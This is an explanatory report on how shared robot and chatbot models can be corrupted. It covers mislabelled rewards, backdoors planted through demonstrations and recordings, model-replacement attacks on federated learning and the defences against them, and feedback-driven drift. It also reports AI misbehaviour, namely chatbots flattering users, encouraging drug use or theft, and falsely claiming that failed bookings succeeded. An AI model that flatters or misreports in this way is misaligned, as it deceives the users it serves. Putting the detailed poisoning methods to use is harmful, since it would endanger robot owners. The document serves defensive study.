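Bad examples could enter this process through the demonstrations, the corrections or the success labels. The researchers' operators supplied all three in the experiment, but in a home a success label might be an owner's "thank you".

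### When a failure counts as a success

If someone marks a good run as a failure, the system loses one example and searches for help with a problem that did not exist. Marking a bad run as a success is worse, because the model then imitates it. The search could also amplify this mistake, because a mislabelled failure looks like other failures. The next time a robot fails in the same way, that run may be among the closest matches and get extra weight. The experiment did not include deliberately false labels, so the size of this effect is unknown.

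Random labelling errors may do little harm. In *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025), robots learned to search for objects out of view. A simple check flagged 68.8% of the episodes in one dataset as mislabelled, yet the robot trained on it scored 81.3% for searching, compared with 92.4% for a robot trained on a much cleaner dataset. Both robots completed the whole task 44.4% of the time. The comparison is loose because the datasets came from different set-ups.

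Errors are more dangerous when they all favour the same wrong action. Makers that cannot pay someone to mark every run can use a model to score each run from video. *Robometer* (2026) reports that one such model, RoboReward, often gave full marks when a robot handled the wrong object. Training on its scores did not improve the robot at all in a test with several stages.

A faulty scorer can also raise a robot's success rate while making one kind of failure more common. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using scores from another model, also called Robometer. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the robot also opened the wrong drawer more often, by 10.9 points. When they trained it on the simulator's own record of whether the right drawer had opened, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by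 only 1.6. They then ran the trained models on a real arm and found that training on Robometer's scores had raised the share of trials in which the arm opened the wrong drawer from 8.3% to 24.2%.

Robometer distinguished successes from failures fairly well overall, because most failures were hopeless attempts that scored low. Opening the wrong drawer looked like progress and scored almost as high as success. In the kind of training that Luo and colleagues analyse, the probability of an outcome changes roughly as

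$$p_{\text{new}} \propto p_{\text{old}}\, e^{r/\beta}$$

where $r$ is the outcome's score and $\beta$ works as it does in preference tuning.

The same could happen with polite owners. Suppose a robot asked for the blue cup brings it 20% of the time, a different cup 20% of the time and nothing otherwise. Owners' reactions average 1 for the right cup, 0.9 for the wrong one and 0.1 for none. After training with $\beta$ at 0.5, the robot brings the right cup 43% of the time and the wrong one 35%. A maker that tracked only the success rate would see it more than double. Collective Experience Learning uses a simpler rule, but it too would imitate the wrong-cup runs that owners had praised.

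How far an attacker could steer a robot with false scores depends on the task. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) proves that, for some tasks in a simplified class, an attacker can force the learner towards a chosen behaviour with an amount of tampering that grows more slowly than the length of training. Other tasks in the class resist such an attack.

### Backdoors planted through demonstrations

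An attacker who supplies demonstrations can choose the movements as well as the labels. Four teams planted backdoors this way in models that controlled real robot arms.

*AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents BackdoorVLA, an attack with two triggers: the word "magic" in the instruction and an object in view, which was a blue cube in the real-world tests. When both are present, the arm stops following the instruction and does something else, such as putting a piece of fried chicken in the bin. *State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a slight change in the arm's starting pose as the trigger, and reverses every movement in the poisoned demonstrations so that the arm will fail at its task. *!Imperio, smolVLA* (Bühler and Schutera, 2026) uses an invented command, "!Imperio", to make the arm go to one position and stay there. In the real-world tests in *Sparse Poison,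 Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the trigger is an extra cup, which the arm puts on a plate instead of doing what it was asked.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Poisoning rate | Result with the trigger, on a real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | The images, instructions and movements in some demonstrations | 4% | Did the attacker's task in 50% of trials |
| Guo and colleagues | Some demonstrations, and later the arm's starting pose | 10% | Failed at its own task in about 90% to 98% of trials |
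| Bühler and Schutera | A few episodes added to a dataset | About 1% (3 added to 320) | Failed at its own task in all 90 trials |
| Huang and colleagues | Some demonstrations, the trigger's design and the training itself | About 1% (2 added to 200 per task) | Did the attacker's task in 57.5% of trials |

In simulation, BackdoorVLA succeeded in 58.4% of trials on average across three models, and the attack by Huang and colleagues in 78.2% across four.

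Making a robot fail is much easier than making it do a task the attacker has chosen. Huang and colleagues adapted two earlier attacks, BackdoorVLA and one other, to their own simulated tasks and poisoned 1% of the data. Depending on the model, the triggers stopped the robot from doing its own task in 70% to 94% of trials. But even with the better of the two attacks, the robot completed the attacker's task in only 15.5% of trials. It usually headed for the right object and then failed to grasp it, carry it or put it down properly.

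Some of the failures would have happened without poisoning. Bühler and Schutera's robot arm completed its task only about half the time when the instruction didn't include the trigger word. When it did, a model trained without poisoned data succeeded only 27.8% of the time. One poisoned episode lowered this rate to 6.7%, and three lowered it to zero.

Huang and colleagues used two techniques to achieve their high success rate with so little data. They first adjusted the trigger's texture, size and position in rendered images until the model paid attention to it. They then trained separate add-ons to the weights on clean and poisoned demonstrations, so that the clean majority would not outweigh the poisoned ones, and merged the two. In one simulated test, the full attack succeeded in 86.4% of trials, compared with 20.4% with an ordinary trigger and 68.8% with the tuned trigger but a single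 shared add-on. Someone who knew the model's weights but did not control its training might therefore still do a lot of damage.

Some attacks fail at low poisoning rates. In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026) repeated several earlier attacks on SmolVLA, a small open model that Bühler and Schutera also used. Two attacks that poisoned 2% of the data failed. State Backdoor, at twice the poisoning rate that Guo and colleagues used, succeeded 86% of the time on one dataset and 74% on another. These tests compared the model's outputs on recorded images, without a moving arm.

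Li and colleagues found that in simulation a phrase alone was the most effective trigger (66.7%), followed by a phrase with an object (58.4%) and an object alone (46.2%). A phrase would also be the easiest trigger to use on a home robot, since it could come from a visitor or a television.

Further training on clean data did not remove the backdoor. After 5,000 extra steps, the attack by Huang and colleagues still succeeded in 73.4% of trials, down from 86.4%, while the robot's success rate at its normal tasks fell from 95.2% to 90.2%.

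### Recordings that look harmless

Some developers now add to their recordings by having a world model generate more videos from them. Rathbun, Agha and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines*, consider a company that subtly alters the images in recordings of people steering robots, then sells the recordings. The recordings show safe behaviour, and a robot trained directly on them would behave safely. The danger appears only when a customer uses them to generate more videos.

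In one example, the customer asks for a video of the robot putting a toy train in a gift box and gets a video of it putting a bomb in the box. Rathbun and colleagues tested this attack with nine dangerous objects, generating 20 videos for each. When the customer's instruction was vague and the camera angle slightly unfamiliar to the world model, an average of 42% of the videos showed the dangerous act, compared with about 1% without the attack. With a specific instruction and a familiar angle, 4% showed it. The attacker can choose the angle but not the customer's wording.

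The researchers did not train a robot on these videos, which still had faults such as objects appearing from nowhere. They planted a complete backdoor only in a simple simulated navigation task, by altering 5% of the starting images. The attacks also need access to the world model's weights. Nobody has tested the attacks on the world model that 1X uses for NEO.

A maker that inspected only the recordings it bought would miss this attack. It would also have to check the videos it generated from those recordings, but Rathbun and colleagues found that two existing kinds of automatic check were unreliable or useless for this.

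### What an ordinary owner could do

Someone who only talks to a robot cannot carry out the attacks described above. A poisoned demonstration needs camera images and matching arm movements, which conversation does not supply. An owner could say a trigger phrase, but somebody else would have to plant the backdoor first.

Praise is easier to misuse. If owners' reactions served as success labels, a hostile owner could set up situations in which the robot was likely to make a particular mistake, then praise the mistake. As with ratings of spoken answers, the owner can only reward what the robot already does. No one has tested whether an owner could plant a backdoor this way, for example by praising a mistake only when a certain vase was on the table.

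Fleet size also affects how much of the training data one hostile owner can poison. In the day-long run with 96 robots, an average robot supplied about 1% of the attempts and the busiest supplied 2.3%, so a single hostile owner could reach the poisoning rate that Huang and colleagues used. In the invented fleet of 20,000, reaching 1% would again take about 200 robots, or far fewer for an unusual chore. For language models, the number of poisoned examples seems to matter more than their share. Bühler and Schutera leave open whether the same is true of robots.

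When a 1X employee steers NEO remotely, the employee's movements can become a demonstration, so a dishonest operator would have everything that a data-poisoning attack requires. The owner has only indirect influence. An owner could ask the operator to throw away a cup whenever the vase was on the table, but if the recording included that request, the model would mostly learn to throw cups away when asked. To plant a backdoor, the owner would have to get the operator to do something that did not match the recorded instruction.

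If owners could guide a robot's arm by hand or steer it through an app, this obstacle would disappear, because the owners would supply the movements. Such a robot could also learn badly from honest owners. In the early stage of Collective Experience Learning, corrections from a single robot could leave the model worse at three of the harder tasks than demonstrations alone. The researchers suggest that the model had adapted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. Keeping an owner's corrections in that owner's robot would stop them from affecting anyone else.

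An attacker may not need a robot if the maker trains on public data. LeRobot, a platform for low-cost robots, had a collection of about 22,900 episodes from many contributors. Poisoning 1% of it would take roughly 230 episodes. Bühler and Schutera made their poisoned episodes by editing existing recordings, which requires no robot.

### Checking runs and contributors

Accurate success labels help defend against several of these attacks. The poisoned demonstrations of Guo and colleagues and of Huang and colleagues leave the requested task undone, so a system that imitates only successful runs would reject them, provided that the contributor does not also choose the label. Bühler and Schutera's episodes would be even easier to catch, because the picture and the target position stay the same for 15 seconds.

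A maker could apply this to praise by having staff review a sample of the runs that owners liked and compare each request with what the robot did. Owners would have to accept that strangers might watch video from their homes.

Knowing which robot made each recording also helps. Collective Experience Learning labels every run with a run number and the software process that controlled the robot, mainly to cope with crashes. Without these labels, the system could pair a movement with an image from a different moment, and the model would learn from the mismatch without any error message. A maker could use similar labels to limit each robot's share of the training data, or to remove all data from a suspicious robot.

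The researchers tested the new model on robots that had contributed no data, to see whether it works beyond the machines and rooms it learned from. Ordinary tests like this one, and small trial releases, can miss a backdoor because a backdoored model can do normal tasks almost as well as a clean one. On the real arm, Huang and colleagues' backdoored model completed 60% of its normal tasks, compared with 62.5% for a clean model.

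Testers should also count different kinds of failure separately, since the overall success rate would not have revealed the wrong-drawer problem. Before training, a maker can run a check from Luo and colleagues that compares the average score for each kind of failure with the scores of the runs it could replace. If the failure scores higher, training will probably make it more common. The check predicted the outcome correctly in all nine of their studies.

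### Searching for the trigger

A different approach is to look for triggers while the robot is working. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that first records how the model's internal signals behave during a few normal runs. If the signals later become abnormal, the defence covers small parts of the camera image one at a time. If covering one part brings the signals back to normal, it paints over that part and lets the robot continue. If no small part explains the change, it switches to a fail-safe mode.

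In simulation, this lowered the success rate of BadVLA, a backdoor attack with a visual trigger, from 100% to 7.0% on average. The robot did its normal tasks about as well as before. Compressing the images or adding noise to them had no effect on the attack.

The method covers only triggers that occupy a small part of the image, so it would not find a spoken phrase or an unusual starting pose. For triggers in the instruction, Li and colleagues had a language model screen the text, which reduced BackdoorVLA's success rate on one robot model from 75.4% to 54.7%. Adding a protective sentence to every instruction stopped the attack completely but also stopped the robot from completing any normal task.

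### Limits that training cannot change

Whatever a model has learned, its commands pass through the software that drives the motors. A maker can set limits on speed, force and reach there and keep them out of training, so that no demonstration, label or new weights can change them. The maker has to store these limits separately from the model, or a bad update could replace both. If the model commands an arm to move at one metre per second and the limit is 0.25 metres per second, the arm would hit a person with one-sixteenth of the energy it would have had at the commanded speed, because the energy of a moving arm grows with the square of its speed.

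Strict limits on force and speed make a robot less useful. It may be too weak to open a stiff drawer, or slower than its owner will tolerate. The limits also don't prevent gentle movements that cause harm, such as putting a fork in a microwave, which takes no more force than putting it in a dishwasher. To forbid metal in the microwave, the maker needs software that recognises a fork, and if that software also learns from customers' homes, an attacker may be able to corrupt it too. Training it only on the maker's own data would be safer.

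Stopping the robot is not always safe either. The frozen arm in Bühler and Schutera's experiment would have stayed within any reasonable limit on speed or force, but a robot that froze while holding a pan of boiling water would still be dangerous. So the fixed software must also be able to put things down safely.

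## Corrupted updates when devices train locally

A maker that trains on conversations, ratings or recordings can inspect them first. With federated learning, it sees only the weight changes that each robot sends back. An attacker who controls a robot's software can make it send any numbers they choose, without training anything.

### How the server combines what devices learned

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed the basic method, federated averaging, for phones and tablets. Training proceeds in rounds. The server picks $m$ devices at random and sends them the current weights, $w_t$. Device $i$ trains on its own data and returns its change $\Delta_i$, which is its new weights minus $w_t$. The server adds the mean change to the shared weights:

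$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Delta_i$$

The next round starts from $w_{t+1}$. The original version gives more weight to devices that trained on more examples, so a device could increase its influence by overstating how many it had.

Averaging separately trained models doesn't always produce a good one. McMahan and colleagues got a poor result when they averaged two digit-recognition models that had started from different random weights, but when both had started from the same weights, the average was better than either model. In federated averaging, every device in a round starts from the same weights.

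Local training appeals to robot makers mainly because recordings of people's homes stay in the home. Phones normally train only while they are charging and on wifi, and a robot on its dock would meet both conditions for hours a day. McMahan and colleagues mentioned devices that send corrupted updates but left the problem out of scope.

### Phones use it, home robots apparently don't

No maker of consumer robots appears to have documented using federated learning. *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Wang and Gong, 2025) describes a version of the method as widely deployed in robotics but names no product. A survey, *AI-IoT-Robotics Integration* (2026), discusses only what the method "can support" in a fleet.

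The documented consumer uses of federated learning are mostly on phones. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) lists next-word prediction and emoji suggestions in Google's keyboard, Gboard, among other features. Apple has used federated learning for speech recognition in Siri and for its QuickType keyboard, according to *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). The closest use to a talking robot is the model that detects "Hey Google", which Google was improving with federated learning, according to *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (McMahan and Thakurta, 2022).

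A robot's language model is much harder to train this way. According to the 2024 overview, existing systems can reliably train only models with millions of weights, and Google's newer system had reached 10 million by 2026. The video generator behind 1X's NEO has 14 billion weights. A maker could partly avoid this problem by training only a small add-on to the model. *RoboFL* (2026), a method for research robots, exchanges only the weights of such add-ons. It does not formally guarantee privacy, since the changes may still leak information.

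Laboratory robots have also learned household jobs through federated training. *FedVLA* (2025) tested this on an arm that collected rubbish, opened a drawer and sorted pills, and reports that plain averaging generalised poorly. A likely reason, according to *ForgeVLA* (2026), is that devices with different data pull the shared model in different directions, and robots differ in their bodies and tasks as well as their surroundings. These differences also make a false update harder to recognise.

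### One device can replace the model

An attacker who simply trains on poisoned examples at home achieves little, because averaging dilutes the poisoned change with everyone else's. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, found a way round this that they called model replacement. Suppose the attacker has prepared a backdoored model with weights $X$ and wants the whole fleet to run it. Late in training, the honest changes point in many directions and nearly cancel out. The attacker therefore sends

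$$\Delta_{\text{attack}} = m\,(X - w_t)$$

The server divides the attacker's multiplied change by $m$, the number of robots in the round, adds it to $w_t$ and gets roughly $X$. With 100 robots, the attacker only has to multiply the change by 100.

The researchers tested the attack on a word predictor with 10 million weights. They treated about 83,000 Reddit users as separate devices and sampled 100 per round. One of the backdoors made the model complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". A single attacker in a single round raised the model's accuracy on the backdoor to almost 100%, without reducing its accuracy on ordinary text. When they planted ten backdoors at once, accuracy on each reached at least 90%.

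The backdoors then faded as honest devices kept training, though even a badly chosen one lasted more than 20 rounds. Backdoors triggered by rare sentences lasted longer, because few honest users wrote anything that would overwrite them. Backdoors planted late in training also lasted longer, and a robot's model would be at that stage if its maker kept refining it after sale.

An attacker with several devices can keep renewing the backdoor. Eight of 80,000 devices were enough for an average backdoor accuracy of 50% over 100 rounds. Poisoning only the training data required far more devices. The paper gives 400 in one place and 2.5% of all devices, or about 2,000, in another.

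*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes model replacement as less realistic than slow poisoning over many rounds, because it needs good timing and produces conspicuously large changes. However, an attacker doesn't need to know the server's exact settings. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that the attacker could raise the multiplier a little each round until the backdoor appears, and multipliers well below the full one also worked.

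### Compromised and imaginary robots

Suppose the hypothetical fleet of 20,000 robots uses federated averaging, with 100 robots sampled per round, and an attacker controls 1% of the fleet, or 200 robots. The chance that a round includes none of the attacker's robots is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, so about 63% of rounds include at least one. Even if the attacker controlled only one robot, the server would pick it 15 times on average in 3,000 rounds, the length of one of Google's training runs for Gboard.

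Selection is not really random, either. In the older Gboard system, only 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones contributed during a 38-day run. Daly and colleagues explain that the server was more likely to choose phones that were available often or when few others were. An attacker could exploit this by leaving their robots on the charger day and night.

The attacker may not need any robots. Unless the server checks that each change comes from a real robot, a program on a laptop could pose as hundreds of robots and send a change for each. A maker can prevent this by building a secret key into every robot and accepting only changes signed with one of those keys. But a real robot that its owner has altered, or that somebody has broken into, would still sign false changes. Trust scores like those for chatbot users would help only if the robot had sent false changes before.

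A stronger check is to confirm which program produced the change. Intel's OpenFL system can run training inside a protected area of a device's processor, so the server can verify the code before accepting the result. This would stop an attacker from multiplying a change by 100, but not from playing false recordings to the robot's microphone, since the correct program would still train on them.

### Rules that limit extreme changes

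Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that no rule based on a fixed weighted sum of the changes can tolerate even one participant that sends arbitrary changes. To compare the alternatives on a single model weight, suppose nine robots report a change of 1 and a tenth reports −50.

| Rule | What the server does | Combined change |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | Averages all ten | −4.1 |
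| Clipping at 2 | Shrinks anything larger than 2 to that size, then averages | 0.7 |
| Median | Takes the middle value | 1 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and the lowest, then averages the rest | 1 |
| Krum | Picks the one change that lies closest to its neighbours | 1 |

A real change consists of millions of numbers. The median and the trimmed mean handle each weight separately, as *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) describes. Clipping multiplies a device's whole change $\Delta_i$ by $\min(1, S/\lVert\Delta_i\rVert)$, where $\lVert\Delta_i\rVert$ is the overall size of the change and $S$ is the largest size allowed.

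Krum also compares whole changes. If the maker expects at most $f$ attackers among $m$ devices, it gives each change the score

$$s_i = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

where $N_i$ contains the $m-f-2$ changes nearest to $\Delta_i$, and applies the change with the lowest score. According to *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021), the rule assumes that $m \ge 2f+3$, which for 100 robots means no more than 48 attackers. A variant called MultiKrum averages several low-scoring changes. Practitioners often preferred it because it performed better, but it had no proof of robustness until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, supplied one.

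The median and trimmed mean also require attackers to be in the minority, and *Secure Distributed On-Device Learning Networks With Byzantine Adversaries* (2019) adds that the trimmed mean requires knowing how many there are. The invented fleet seems to meet these conditions, since it averages one compromised robot per round. But the proofs mostly cover an attacker who wants to stop the model from learning. Someone planting a backdoor wants the model to learn its normal task well, so that the maker releases it.

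### Staying within the limits

An attacker who knows the rule can design a change that passes it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained their backdoored model to minimise

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{anomaly}}$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ measures errors on both the normal task and the backdoor, and $L_{\text{anomaly}}$ measures how suspicious the change would look to the server's detector. Against clipping, the attacker can simply scale the change up to the limit, which the server tells every device. With 1,000 devices in a round, the backdoor still worked for some trigger sentences when the attacker controlled 50 of them. The researchers could stop it with a tighter limit and added random noise, but the model then became much worse at predicting ordinary words.

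If an attacker controlled 1% of the invented fleet, five or more of the 100 robots in a round would be compromised only about once in 300 rounds, so clipping would offer real protection. It would offer much less if the attacker controlled 5%.

Krum made the attack easier. Updates from honest participants were noisy and widely scattered, so a backdoored model close to the current one often had the lowest score. That model then became the new shared model without being averaged with the others, so the attacker did not have to scale up the update.

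The median is harder to exploit in a single round, but attackers can shift it gradually. Suppose nine honest robots report changes of 0.6, 0.7 and so on up to 1.4, with a median of 1. Four attackers who all report 0.6 lower the median to 0.8. None of them is an outlier, since an honest robot also reported 0.6. A shift this small may not matter in one round, but the attackers can push in the same direction every time the server picks them.

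Later attacks adapt during training. In *Stealth by Conformity* (2025), the attacker uses indirect signs of how the server handled earlier corrupted updates to decide how much to disguise the next one. This raised the attack success rate by an average of 47% across two datasets and nine robust aggregation rules.

### Several models and a vote

Fang and colleagues studied federated reinforcement learning, in which each device learns by trial and error and the devices pool what they have learned. They found a weakness in earlier defences and proposed a new one. Their attack tries to turn the combined change in the wrong direction while keeping its size inconspicuous. If $A$ is the combined change without the attack and $A'$ the combined change with it, the attacker maximises

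$$\left\lVert \frac{A}{\lVert A \rVert} - \frac{A'}{\lVert A' \rVert} \right\rVert$$

Dividing by the lengths leaves only the directions, so this number grows with the angle between the two changes. The attacker then looks for the size that does the most damage.

The tests used simulated problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and nine of the 30 devices were malicious. In a simulated landing task, the attack cut the score of a model trained with the median from 219.3 to −33.3. It also cut the pole-balancing score of FedPG-BR, a rule designed for this kind of learning, from 500 to 101.4. When the attacker could see only the malicious devices' own changes, FedPG-BR's score still fell to 242.6.

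The new defence divides the devices into groups and trains a separate model in each. A device runs all the models and takes the action most of them output. With five groups, each using FedPG-BR, the pole-balancing score stayed at 500 under attack.

Fang and colleagues also prove how many malicious devices such a vote can withstand. If the winning action has $v_1$ votes before the attack and the runner-up has $v_2$, the choice cannot change as long as the number of malicious devices is at most

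$$n' = \left\lfloor \frac{v_1 - v_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $t$ is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. Five groups that all agree can withstand two malicious devices. If they split four to one, they can withstand one, and if they split three to two, none. The nine attackers in the tests were therefore well beyond the guarantee. The robust rules inside the groups probably made the difference, because the defence failed when the groups used plain averaging.

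For an arm, whose movements can take any value, the method replaces the vote with a kind of median of the proposed movements. Fang and colleagues prove that $n'$ malicious devices can shift the result by at most

$$\frac{2w\,(K-n')}{K-2n'}$$

where $K$ is the number of groups and $w$ is the largest distance between one group's proposal and the combined choice before the attack. With five groups, two malicious devices and a $w$ of 1 cm, the arm could end up at most 6 cm from where it would have gone. That might be acceptable for picking up a sock but not for pouring boiling water.

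Extending the guarantee to the invented fleet would take a lot of computation. To withstand 200 compromised robots, even a unanimous vote needs 401 groups of about 50 robots, and every robot would have to run 401 models before each decision. This might be feasible for a tiny wake-word detector, but hardly for anything larger. The guarantee holds even in the worst case, where every compromised robot is in a different group.

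The tests also provide little evidence about backdoors or real homes. The attack is designed to worsen the model's overall performance, and Fang and colleagues leave targeted attacks to future work. They imitated varied surroundings by adding a little random noise to the rewards, but real homes differ far more than that. Among more recent papers, *When to Intervene?* (2026) treats the timing of an attacker's interference during a device's trial as a separate part of the attack, which it says earlier studies had not done. *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the usual robust rules work less well when devices learn continuously by trial and error.

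### When an honest household looks like an attack

All the robust rules reduce the effect of unusual changes, including legitimate ones from unusual households. Suppose five of the 100 robots in a round live with people who have speech difficulties after a stroke. To recognise their speech, the wake-word model needs one weight to rise by 10, so these five robots report that change while the other 95 report none. The plain mean raises the weight by 0.5. The median and a trimmed mean that drops five values from each end both leave it unchanged. Clipping each change at 1 before averaging raises the weight by 0.05, so the model still adapts, but at a tenth of the speed of the plain mean.

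Five attackers who each reported 10 would produce the same figures, so the figures can't show whether the server is protecting the fleet or ignoring updates from the people who most need the robot to adapt. The server could also ignore updates from speakers of a rare dialect, or from a household with very unusual furniture.

*FedPCA* (2025) found this conflict in experiments with devices that held either rare data or wrongly labelled data. The shared model made larger errors on both than on common data. Methods that gave more weight to devices with large errors helped those with rare data but also increased the influence of the wrong labels. Adding a robust method reduced the influence of both the rare data and the wrong labels.

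Even with no attacker present, using the median instead of the mean cut the accuracy of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word predictor from 19.3% to 16.2%. They attribute such losses to discarding many honest users' contributions. *FedStrategist* (2025) tested several rules with five attackers among 20 devices and found that Krum failed completely when the devices' data differed strongly. No rule was best in all conditions, so the paper proposes software that switches between them.

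*Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports a "fairness collapse" affecting minority data in a test on network-intrusion data, when device updates were combined by taking their median. All the devices in that test had similar mixtures of data, and the effect would probably be worse if the mixtures differed. None of these tests involved dialects, disabilities or robots, so the size of the problem in a home is unknown.

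Some of these users may be missing from a round before any rule applies. McMahan and colleagues noted that speakers of American and British English probably charge their phones at different times, so the timing of a round can affect whose English the model learns. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) warns that the owner of a wrongly excluded device may lose access to later training and stop trusting the system. It asks developers to weigh these effects against the harm an undetected attacker could do.

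A maker could train a separate model for people with similar speech, but an attacker can easily take over a small group. Under Krum's condition, a group with five honest robots can tolerate only two false ones. The maker could instead let each robot keep a small personal add-on that never leaves the home, as with Miko's wake-word training. The robot would then adapt to the stroke survivor whatever the server did with its updates, but the next person with similar speech would have to start from scratch. Before choosing a rule, the maker could also pay people with unusual speech to record test phrases and compare how well the model understands them under each rule.

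### The server may not be allowed to look

Robust rules have to examine individual changes, which conflicts with the privacy that federated learning is meant to provide, because changes can reveal what is in the recordings. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a simple text model in which the weights that changed show exactly which words a person typed.

Secure aggregation addresses this by letting the server see only the total. In a simple version, pairs of devices agree on secret random numbers, which one device adds to its change and the other subtracts. Each masked change looks meaningless on its own, but the random numbers cancel in the sum. In the earlier example with nine changes of 1 and one of −50, the server would see only the total, −41, which ten robots each reporting −4.1 would also produce. It could not compute the median or Krum's scores, or trace the −50 to a particular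 robot. It could ask robots to clip their own changes, but a compromised robot would ignore the request.

*ByzSecAgg* (2023) proposes a protocol that resists malicious updates while keeping each device's update hidden. Secure aggregation is demanding even without this protection. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, write that Google has deployed two generations of it at scale, but that its use was limited because devices had to stay online through several rounds of messages. Their newer protocol, which Google uses to collect statistics, needs only one message from each device and, like the earlier ones, reveals only combined results.

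In Google's newer system for training Gboard, phones upload encrypted training data instead of weight changes, and a protected area of the server's processor decrypts it. Only programs that Google has published in advance can read the data there, so outsiders can check what they do. Daly and colleagues built this for privacy and speed and report no tests against poisoning. But a hijacked phone in such a system can send only false text, not a weight change multiplied by 100. In principle, the published program could also filter contributions without showing them to anyone at Google.

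The new system also makes phones' influence on the model more equal. In one Japanese-language run, it used all 17.8 million uploads collected in about six days. For an English model, it limited each phone to three of 5,000 rounds, compared with up to eight under the old system, so an attacker would gain no extra influence by keeping a phone plugged in all night.

A robot maker that copied this design would have to give up the simplest promise of federated learning, that recordings stay in the home, because they would be uploaded in encrypted form. Gascón and Raykova expect researchers to keep finding flaws in protected processors that let attackers infer what is inside. Video from a bedroom is also much more sensitive than most of what people type on a phone, and there is far more of it to upload.

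## Drift without an attacker

Honest users can also spoil a shared model by rewarding what they like. In the best-documented case, which involved no attack, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update in April 2025 that made the chatbot flatter people, then withdrew it within days.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong with the update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users gave ChatGPT's replies.

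OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. Its early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding flattery in check. OpenAI did not publish the weights of these rewards, but a small example shows how the balance can tip. Suppose the main reward scores a frank reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users' thumbs score them at 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs make up a share $\lambda$ of the total, the flattering reply scores higher when

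$$0.6(1-\lambda) + 0.9\lambda > 0.8(1-\lambda) + 0.5\lambda$$

which is true for any $\lambda$ above one third. A maker that raised the share from 10% to 30% would still see the frank reply win, and might conclude that it was safe to go a little further.

OpenAI's usual tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests that could hold up a release measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

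The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The user trial could hardly have caught the problem because, like the new reward, it largely measured whether people liked the answers in the short term. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to add tests for flattery and to block releases over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good.

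### What happened when Meta rewarded hearts

OpenAI released several changes together, so its account does not show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a cleaner test at Meta, reported in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of Meta's chatbot would mark a reply with a heart, which users do for about one reply in 1,000. They then trained three versions of the chatbot's language model that differed only in the weight given to this prediction, and tested each on at least a million requests from real users.

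| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, so the training reinforced goodbyes. The most heavily tuned version sometimes said goodbye at every turn, and both tuned versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual company, which are close to what a companion robot is for.

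Flattery can come from sources other than ratings. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three flattery tests on three open models after each stage of training. Before any preference tuning, the models' scores were already at least 92% of their scores after it. Preference tuning increased the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. One model's agreement with users' opinions rose most, from 82% to 94%, after a later stage that rewarded answers a computer could check.

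These models learned from published datasets rather than customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the study does not rule out OpenAI's explanation. But a maker should measure how much its model flatters users before training it on their ratings. Otherwise it may blame the ratings for flattery that was already present.

### Treating susceptible users differently

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of what a model learns when some users reward harmful answers. The researchers used a small open model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round of conversations, the researchers tuned the model with KTO, a training method that uses a good-or-bad rating for each reply, and used the tuned model in the next round.

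Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In simulated therapy sessions, the model encouraged people who wanted to take drugs or steal, because those users rated encouragement highly. When a booking tool failed, the model told users the booking had gone through.

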